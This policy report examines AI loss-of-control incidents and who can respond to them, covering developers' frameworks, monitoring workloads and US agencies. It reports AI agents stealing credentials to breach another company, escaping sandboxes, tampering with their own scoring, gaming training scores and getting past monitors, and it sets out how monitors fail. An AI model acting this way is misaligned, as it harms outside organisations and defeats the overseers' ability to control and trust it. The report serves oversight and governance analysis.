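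For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. A circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the AI system if the breaker itself breaks. For an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each needs approval at a higher level and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Responders have to neutralise an adversary before lifting the restrictions because it adapts, and might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions end.

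Responders may not know which kind they are facing. The Hugging Face attack had features of both, since the agents coordinated their actions but had a trivial aim. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. This favours starting with an automatic circuit breaker, which is useful in both cases, and then deciding whether to escalate.

His scale also doesn't quite fit his definition of loss of control, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Class 0 includes events that a developer can easily stop without help, and these would be better described as control incidents.

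Class 2 is the hardest part of the framework to accept. He writes that such a shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so it would need very strong verification and the highest level of political approval. Yet he leaves detection and verification outside the paper's scope and doubts that strong verification could come quickly. A leader could use the scale to see what a shutdown might involve, but not to judge when the evidence would justify one. His case for resilience is more practical, because backup power, food supplies and medicine stocks would reduce the harm from a shutdown and be useful in other disasters too.

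It is also unclear who would make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of senior American security officials had to recommend a response. Rehearsing the discussion does not give anyone the legal power to act. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and authority open, and wanted both settled as part of federal readiness. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

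### One incident from first alert to restart

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Saturday the research agent uses a decoy password that the developer's security team planted in the shared folder. A monitor automatically freezes the job under a shutdown policy that senior leaders approved before the run, so nobody has to be awake to authorise the freeze.

The engineer on call reads the raw logs instead of the agent's progress report. The agent was short of training data and had been searching for more. She saves a copy of its single-use machine, then pauses every agent running the same model, which stops the work of three research teams. She needs written authority to pause the agents without asking the teams' managers, who have deadlines and may be asleep.

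By 03:00 she has found that another copy of the agent took a genuine access token from the folder the previous evening. That copy used the token to enter the systems of a company that labels data for the developer, and downloaded another customer's files. The developer's incident lead, whose authority comes from the developer's executives, telephones the labelling company, which issued the token and is the only one that can cancel it. Its staff cancel the token and search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account. They don't need the developer's permission, because the labelling company owns the system.

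The incident lead also asks the cloud provider to isolate the affected machines and keep its network records. If the provider's contract with the developer doesn't cover emergencies, the night staff may reasonably hesitate to cut off a large customer when the request comes from a caller they can't identify.

On Saturday morning, investigators check whether somebody instructed the agent. They search its downloads for hidden commands and run a second check with another company's model. They find no such instructions, so they classify the event as a control incident. The developer's lawyers work out which reports the law requires, and the executives decide whether to send CAISSI and the NSA a voluntary report. The agencies can advise, but the October practices give them no power to order the agents shut down.

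The incident would be much more serious if the provider's records showed that a transfer large enough to contain the model's weights had gone to a hosting company abroad. Each earlier step relied on ownership, a contract or a company policy, but none of these would give the developer authority over that company, so it could only ask for help. A government might act through the police or a foreign counterpart, but that could take days, and a copy could move again in the meantime. On Gruetzemacher's scale, the response might rise from Class 0 to Class 1.

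Suppose instead that the records show no such transfer. Two weeks later, engineers have replaced every credential in the folder, rebuilt the machines and confirmed that the new controls stop a replay of the incident. Senior leaders record the remaining risk and approve the restart. The agencies recommend bringing in outside auditors, but the auditors have no veto under the practices. The labelling company decides for itself whether to let the developer back in, and it may want to see the replay first.

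### Does the guidance leave out the victims?

The TechRadar article argues that the October practices serve developers and neglect the organisations their agents attack. Its writer is chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, so he has some commercial interest in this view. He says that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party and that none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Developers who follow the practices would warn these parties, but the practices don't explain how a victim could detect the attack without a warning.

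He also points out that the four monitoring layers leave out identity systems, which record the accounts and tokens an agent uses to enter other people's services. These records are useful because the agent does not write them. Under the practices, a developer should cancel credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest, as the labelling company had to.

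Late notice can leave investigators without evidence, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Under such a policy, Australia's 84-day wait for news of the Medicare incident would have left six days to save the oldest logs. By one account, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

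In the agencies' defence, they wrote a first document for a particular audience and said so. A victim can also use NIST's general incident response guide, since from its side the event is an intrusion. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes that guide's audience as every organisation's incident response team. NIST is updating the guide, and it said that later phases may address agentic AI further, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

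This answers the complaint about scope better than the complaint about notice. Advice on how to confine an unreleased model would be of little use to a hospital, and it made sense to start with the few companies whose agents were causing the trouble. But the practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to a prompt warning, and a victim who has no contract with the developer can rely only on whatever the law requires. The National Law Review predicts that courts and insurers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which might eventually help victims recover their losses but would not get them warned at the time of the attack.

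Other organisations can also find guidance before NIST's next phase. Japan AISI wrote its guide for organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and response teams. The TechRadar article has advice that is useful even for companies that use no agents. It recommends publishing a contact address that a developer can find, keeping access logs for longer than 90 days, and treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim to check.

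## What can AI developers do themselves?

AI developers can do more than anyone else to prevent a loss of control, because they hold the models, run the training and keep the logs. They also bear much of the cost when a safeguard delays a release. They do very well on two of the five tests of capacity and mandate, access and expertise, but badly on a third, independence. They have substantial resources and authority, but both are limited in ways that matter here.

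### What only developers have

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during a test in which it had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The transcript alone could not show why it published the package, so Anthropic tested whether the belief made a difference by going back to points in the recorded run, changing the evidence the model saw and letting it continue. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

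Anthropic then corrected its July account, which had called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because of what the models wrote about their surroundings. It now says the models were reckless and tended to read the evidence in ways that let them continue. An outsider with only the transcripts would have struggled to correct the first explanation.

Developers can also test how training affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a large model in 80 real training environments where it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), attacked outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several public ones behaved less badly. This is useful evidence that faulty training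 contributes to such behaviour, although another AI model simulated all the systems under attack.

A developer can undo training that goes wrong. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its scores and began writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned.

A developer can also stop its own models if it knows where they are running. OpenAI has built a central switch called Control Room for this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room before producing any output. Control Room denies permission if staff or an automatic monitor has stopped the job. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a job is stopped because the software stores recent permissions to save time. If Control Room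 fails, all requests to frontier research models stop until it works again. OpenAI also searches for models running outside the system, which might have revealed the version that staff missed in the July shutdown.

A developer can use these powers on its own computers without anyone's permission, and some laws now require it to prepare. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which put duties on developers concerning loss of control. But a developer cannot cancel a password that another company issued or shut down a copy of its model on somebody else's server.

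### Company frameworks for loss of control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that describe which dangers they look for and how they will respond. One of OpenAI's two, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, is mainly for meeting Californian and European law. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the definition includes a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as loss of control by this definition, even though OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them.

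The framework has three tiers of capability:

- At Tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations where somebody has prompted it heavily.
- At Tier 2, a model works roughly as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. It could, for example, hide a flaw in software that survives expert review.
- At Tier 3, a model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

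OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds further safeguards. It calls the tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The tiers depend on tests, and a model able to evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability from a test. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

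These rules apply mostly to deployment, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest published version seems to be from April 2025, also covers models under development. If one crosses a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI has to apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In practice, hacking ability triggered this rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had complained that cyber was the only category to trigger safeguards against misaligned models. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers might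 therefore not trigger them. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework in September to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The earlier version had set warning levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly the point at which a model starts to think deceptively. Reaching an alert threshold triggers a response plan.

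Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The 2025 version, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* compares with rivals' plans, called for a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The new version relies heavily on public goals and regular risk reports. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to ensure that models do not cause harm autonomously. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader can't easily tell from this estimate what the company would have to do if the rating rose again.

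Company insiders make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind's response plans go to internal councils. Anthropic's 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the closest to an outside body in any of these arrangements. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

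### What the developers changed in 2026

After its July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them, for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training were running again. New classifiers in the test environments block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person.

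Anthropic also asked its testing partners to verify each sandbox before use and to confirm that every task has a solution. It wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false.

The same post reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April and was not a response to the incidents. Most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties, where its incidents happened. The company's threat model had not covered this danger, so the reassignment did little to reduce it.

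OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by halting frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September another model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a large improvement on July, when the decisive alert took eight days, but one success does not establish how reliable the new monitoring is.

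OpenAI nevertheless paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its rebuilt research environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and now trains frontier models with no live internet access.

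The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Since August, OpenAI has also expected responders to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, responders who were unsure let the activity continue. The alert itself may take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so a harmful run could still continue for about an hour.

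### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

Suppose the developer of the research agent wants to continue a training run. The developer's safety case might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would include the network settings and the results of attempts to break out. The writer would also have to list assumptions, for example that the DNS service carries only address lookups. A reviewer could ask somebody to test that assumption, which might expose a mistake like the one OpenAI discovered in September.

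The proposal clearly improves on checking a model only before release, because a model can do harm during training. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Control Room helps enforce the requirement, because agents need an approved safety justification to run.

However, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. It also says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review and oversee the decisions. If the people who want to continue a run write its safety case and their colleagues approve it, the safety case can be well organised and still overstate how safe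 the run is.

### How many people would it take to check the alerts?

Monitoring produces alerts, and somebody has to read them. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents at once. Each takes 100 logged actions an hour, the monitor flags 0.01% of actions, and a person needs ten minutes to check each alert. The number of analysts on duty is then:

analysts = agents × actions per hour × flag rate × minutes per alert ÷ 60

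The agents take 3 million actions an hour, which produces 300 alerts. Checking those alerts takes 50 hours of work, so the developer needs 50 analysts on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering every shift with people who work 40 hours a week takes about 210 staff, before allowing for holidays and illness.

| Share of actions flagged | Alerts per hour | Analysts on duty | Total staff |
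|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 30 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 50 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |

Even the 50 analysts are a minimum. Ordinary alerts would take up all their time, so they could never clear a backlog after an hour with more alerts than usual. The developer could raise the threshold for an alert, but the monitor would then probably miss more real incidents. The developer could also run fewer agents, but would then get less work done.

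Some reviews are already too large for human staff. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, its first scan flagged 9.2 million. At ten minutes each, reviewing those would have taken about 770 people a year, at 2,000 working hours per person. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. By spring 2026, faulty training environments were also appearing faster than Anthropic's staff could fix or remove them. Human reviewers made mistakes too, dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms.

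OpenAI sorts alerts in three stages. Detectors first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and investigative agents decide whether a person needs to see the case. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Suppose an AI reviewer closes 95% of the 300 alerts that arrive each hour. Only 15 an hour then reach a person, which three analysts can handle. But whatever misled the original agent may also fool the reviewer, which is the problem of correlated error again. This happened when Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted its reasoning that nothing was real. They caught the other incidents, and a separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen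 caught these behaviours reliably.

Spot checks are of limited help. If people recheck a random 2% of the 285 alerts the AI reviewer closes each hour, the developer needs about one more analyst on duty. If the reviewer wrongly closes one real incident a day, the spot check has a 2% chance of including it, so staff would discover such a mistake about once every 50 days. OpenAI's detectors of a model's internal activity may be a better second check because they do not depend on the model's written account, although they could also have blind spots.

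Developers can also save staff time by leaving some reviews to the person who started the agent. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long session and lets the user decide whether to continue. The user knows the task and can judge quickly, but may approve too readily because they want it finished.

### Competition and the pledge to pause

OpenAI says its pause weakened its competitive position, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check the facts rigorously first.

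Anthropic made a larger concession in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the next powerful model may come from a company that takes fewer precautions. But a company is most tempted to continue when competitors are close behind, so the new policy removes the pledge when it matters most.

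In 2026, Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning for weeks and later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It says the later delay had nothing to do with any security incident. It also says it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. The delays count in its favour, but they were voluntary, and Anthropic could decide against pausing in future.

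OpenAI would like common standards that let careful companies keep developing AI without falling behind. In a proposal reported on 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, recommended limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

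The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its private code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and a company that doubts its rivals will comply still has a reason to keep going.

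### State attackers

To make its weights harder to steal, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to them, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It said in August that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

Leading states pose threats that no AI company can deal with alone, according to Gekker and colleagues. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the top priority. Companies can make theft harder, but only a government can adopt such a strategy or impose sanctions on the state responsible.

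Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share classified warnings with developers, help vet staff and pay for protection that a company could not justify commercially. A developer can reasonably spend enough to protect its own business, but the wider public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, so society probably needs more protection than makes commercial sense for the developer.

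### Can a developer judge its own work?

Developers have published a lot of embarrassing information about themselves. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, and its revised explanation was less flattering than the first. But outsiders usually learn about such failures only after the company has found them and decided what to say.

Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic now says that its new live monitors would catch such behaviour and that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. This addresses future tests better than it explains why Anthropic didn't search its records sooner.

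Developers may also have safeguards that aren't running everywhere they should be. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not cover a large body of contractors' conversations for 11 months, a gap the company disclosed in August. Those filters were meant to prevent misuse, but a monitor for loss of control could also fail unnoticed.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether a developer has a safety team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since announced agreements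 to give four outside evaluators deep access to its systems.

Outsiders have already found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research discovered several in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and by then OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

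## What can the United States government do?

The United States government can prosecute crimes, spy on foreign hackers and restrict exports, none of which an AI developer can do. It has much less power over what happens on a developer's own computers. No federal agency has a general right to inspect a model before release or to order the shutdown of a misbehaving AI agent, and the officials who understand the models best have little legal authority.

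*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that protecting the country from AI risks is the government's job, although most of the people who understand the technology work for AI companies. The report recommends that the government get better at noticing new dangers, changing policy quickly and containing incidents.

Their main worry is that the government depends on information that companies choose to share. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them can seem more dangerous than a competitor that keeps quiet. Anthropic was criticised after disclosing that, in tests, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes reported misbehaving users to the police or the press. In later tests, other companies' leading models sometimes did the same. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical,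 biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

Egan and colleagues recommended keeping the voluntary system while preparing a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case that system failed. They thought heavy regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI, but argued that preparation would protect the industry from the public reaction to an accident. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident killed nobody, but after that accident and the one at Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years.

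### CAISSI's money and powers

The government's main technical body for AI is CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidance. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised it. An administration could therefore probably abolish it without new legislation.

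CAISI does well on expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that working with the centre had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

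It cannot demand anything from a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it early access to models under voluntary agreements since 2024, and nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the government has a legal duty to act on its advice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a wider voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before broader release if its hacking ability meets a classified threshold. Even if every developer took part, the scheme would miss much of the danger, because most of the agents in the 2026 incidents went wrong during training or testing, often long before release.

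The centre is also very small. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its current annual funding to about $15 million.

The table compares that appropriation with three proposals. Its rough estimates of what each sum would buy are based on spending half the money on specialists, at $400,000 each per year including overheads, and the rest on computing power and other expenses.

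| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Specialists it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current appropriation | 12 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a House bill | 25 |
| $59.2 million | Egan and colleagues | 74 |
| $100 million | The bill's sponsor | 125 |

Even the largest budget would pay for fewer than the 210 people that a single developer might need to check its alerts around the clock. CAISI needs fewer staff because it does not have to watch every agent, but 12 specialists could hardly examine several companies' models in depth as fast as new ones are released.

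H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to that effect in committee, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The figure in the bill is therefore a poor guide to how much money the work requires.

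The House science committee advanced the bill unanimously in June, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as an attempt to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte was then hoping for a December vote on a combined package of AI bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a majority in both chambers, which may not hurt the bill's chances, since the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

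Passing the bill would make the centre more permanent and somewhat better funded, which might help it recruit. The centre would still have no power over developers. The bill only requires a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST.

### Should the experts work for the White House?

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, attributes the removal to Burns's past work as a researcher at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

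In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In August, members of Congress started asking why, as the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News.

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

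There is a reasonable case for the move. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, probably the government's most forceful intervention against an AI developer that year. CAISSI belongs to that department and seems to have tested one of the models days beforehand. Yet Transformer found that a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders drove the decision, and that CAISSI's results had little influence. If its testers had worked near those advisers, they might have had more say. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Some supporters also expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

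Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The fear has some basis, because publication stopped months before the planned move and the White House had already removed one director over his previous employer. An administration that disliked a company could also exaggerate a danger in its models, and outsiders would have no published results to check the claim against.

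Experts can work closer to decision-makers without keeping their findings secret. CAISSI's staff could brief the White House early and still publish their findings on a fixed date, with sensitive details removed. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Without publication, moving the officials gives the president better advice but makes the centre less useful to everyone else. Losing three senior people would also leave the small organisation with fewer staff for testing, unless somebody replaces them.

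### The NSA, CISA and the Energy Department

The NSA has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The agency knows a great deal about how foreign states steal secrets, which CAISI could not learn by testing models. The NSA does not publish the centre's staff numbers or budget.

The NSA can receive voluntary reports of control incidents under the October practices, but neither those practices nor the June order entitles it to demand a developer's model or logs. It may also be lenient in judging a model that it wants to use for espionage. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring* (2026), a partisan site's account of another outlet's reporting, says that the agency worked around a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use Mythos. The same account says that a reorganisation will give the NSA a new AI unit, with full operations expected by mid-January 2027.

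CISA, which Congress established in 2018, defends civilian government networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure defend theirs. It can order civilian agencies to fix their systems, and in June it ordered them to rank software flaws by risk, but it cannot give such orders to an AI developer. If the research agent broke into a hospital, CISA could help the hospital and warn others that used the same software, but the developer would still control the agent and its logs.

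This makes CISA the federal body best suited to helping victims. It is also far larger than CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, 268 times CAISSI's appropriation, though the money would have to cover much more than AI. One gap at CISA is specialist staff. A House bill would create a pilot programme to bring in AI experts from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Another bill would have CISA help agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each agent's access to what its job needs and shut it off if necessary.

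The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since early 2024 to check whether Claude models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Only people with access to nuclear secrets can judge some of the answers, so private testers could not fully replace the agency. The department works with AI companies by agreement and has no general power to make them submit a model for testing.

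The Energy Department's laboratories may be more useful against loss of control for their computers and secure sites than for their knowledge of nuclear weapons, which doesn't help much in deciding whether an AI agent will obey its instructions. A hacking test would probably be safer on an isolated government network than on a contractor's network that somebody has mistakenly connected to the internet. The draft Great American AI Act, the House package from which Obernolte's bills come, would have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared programme for testing AI systems. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISSI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

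### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management.

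Clayton's job includes planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force's authority comes from the president, who can direct federal agencies but cannot give a task force powers over companies that Congress has not granted. The Force's members bring the powers of their own agencies, which may matter more than what the Force can do by itself.

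Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that the government will check companies' safety claims for itself rather than "sit around and wait", according to MeriTalk's summary of the interview. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, with the government able to verify compliance, and that existing product-liability law could hold developers responsible. He opposed a broad slowdown because rival countries would not slow down. His comments leave open who would do the checking, though CAISSI, which has $10 million a year, is the obvious candidate.

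The Force's report is due about 1 February 2027, and Clayton has little time for it. In November he also took over Cairncross's job leading the White House cyber office until the Senate decides on a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which will be the Force's main contact there. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's focus as the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. A control incident fits that focus poorly because nobody told the agent to break in. A prosecutor cannot charge a model, so any case would have to concern what the developer's staff knew or neglected.

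Judged by the five tests of capacity and mandate, the federal bodies compare roughly as follows.

| Body | Access to developers' systems | Expertise | Resources | Authority over developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | By voluntary agreement | Strong on AI models | Very small | None | Weak while it cannot publish |
| NSA centre | By voluntary agreement | Strong on espionage and hacking | Secret | None of its own | Weak, because the NSA also uses the models |
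| CISA | Little, though it can help victims | Strong on networks, seeks more AI specialists | Large, with many other duties | None, but it can order civilian agencies to act | Fair, though its head is a political appointee |
| Energy Department | By voluntary agreement | Strong on nuclear weapons | Large laboratories and computers | No general power over AI models | Fair, though it also works with developers |
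| Super Intelligence Force | Only through other agencies | Borrowed from them | Depends on them | None of its own | Weak, because it answers to the president |

### Who can be hired, and who can be told

The government competes for staff with companies that pay much more. Kratsios told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to attract them for limited "tours of duty". Such appointments would bring in people with recent knowledge, but a tester who expects to return to industry in two years may hesitate to report findings that would embarrass a future employer.

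The White House made recruitment harder when it removed Burns. Few people learn how the most advanced models work without working at one of a handful of companies. If the government excludes anyone who has worked for a company it dislikes, it loses many of the best candidates. Barring new staff from judging their former employer's models would protect independence without excluding these candidates.

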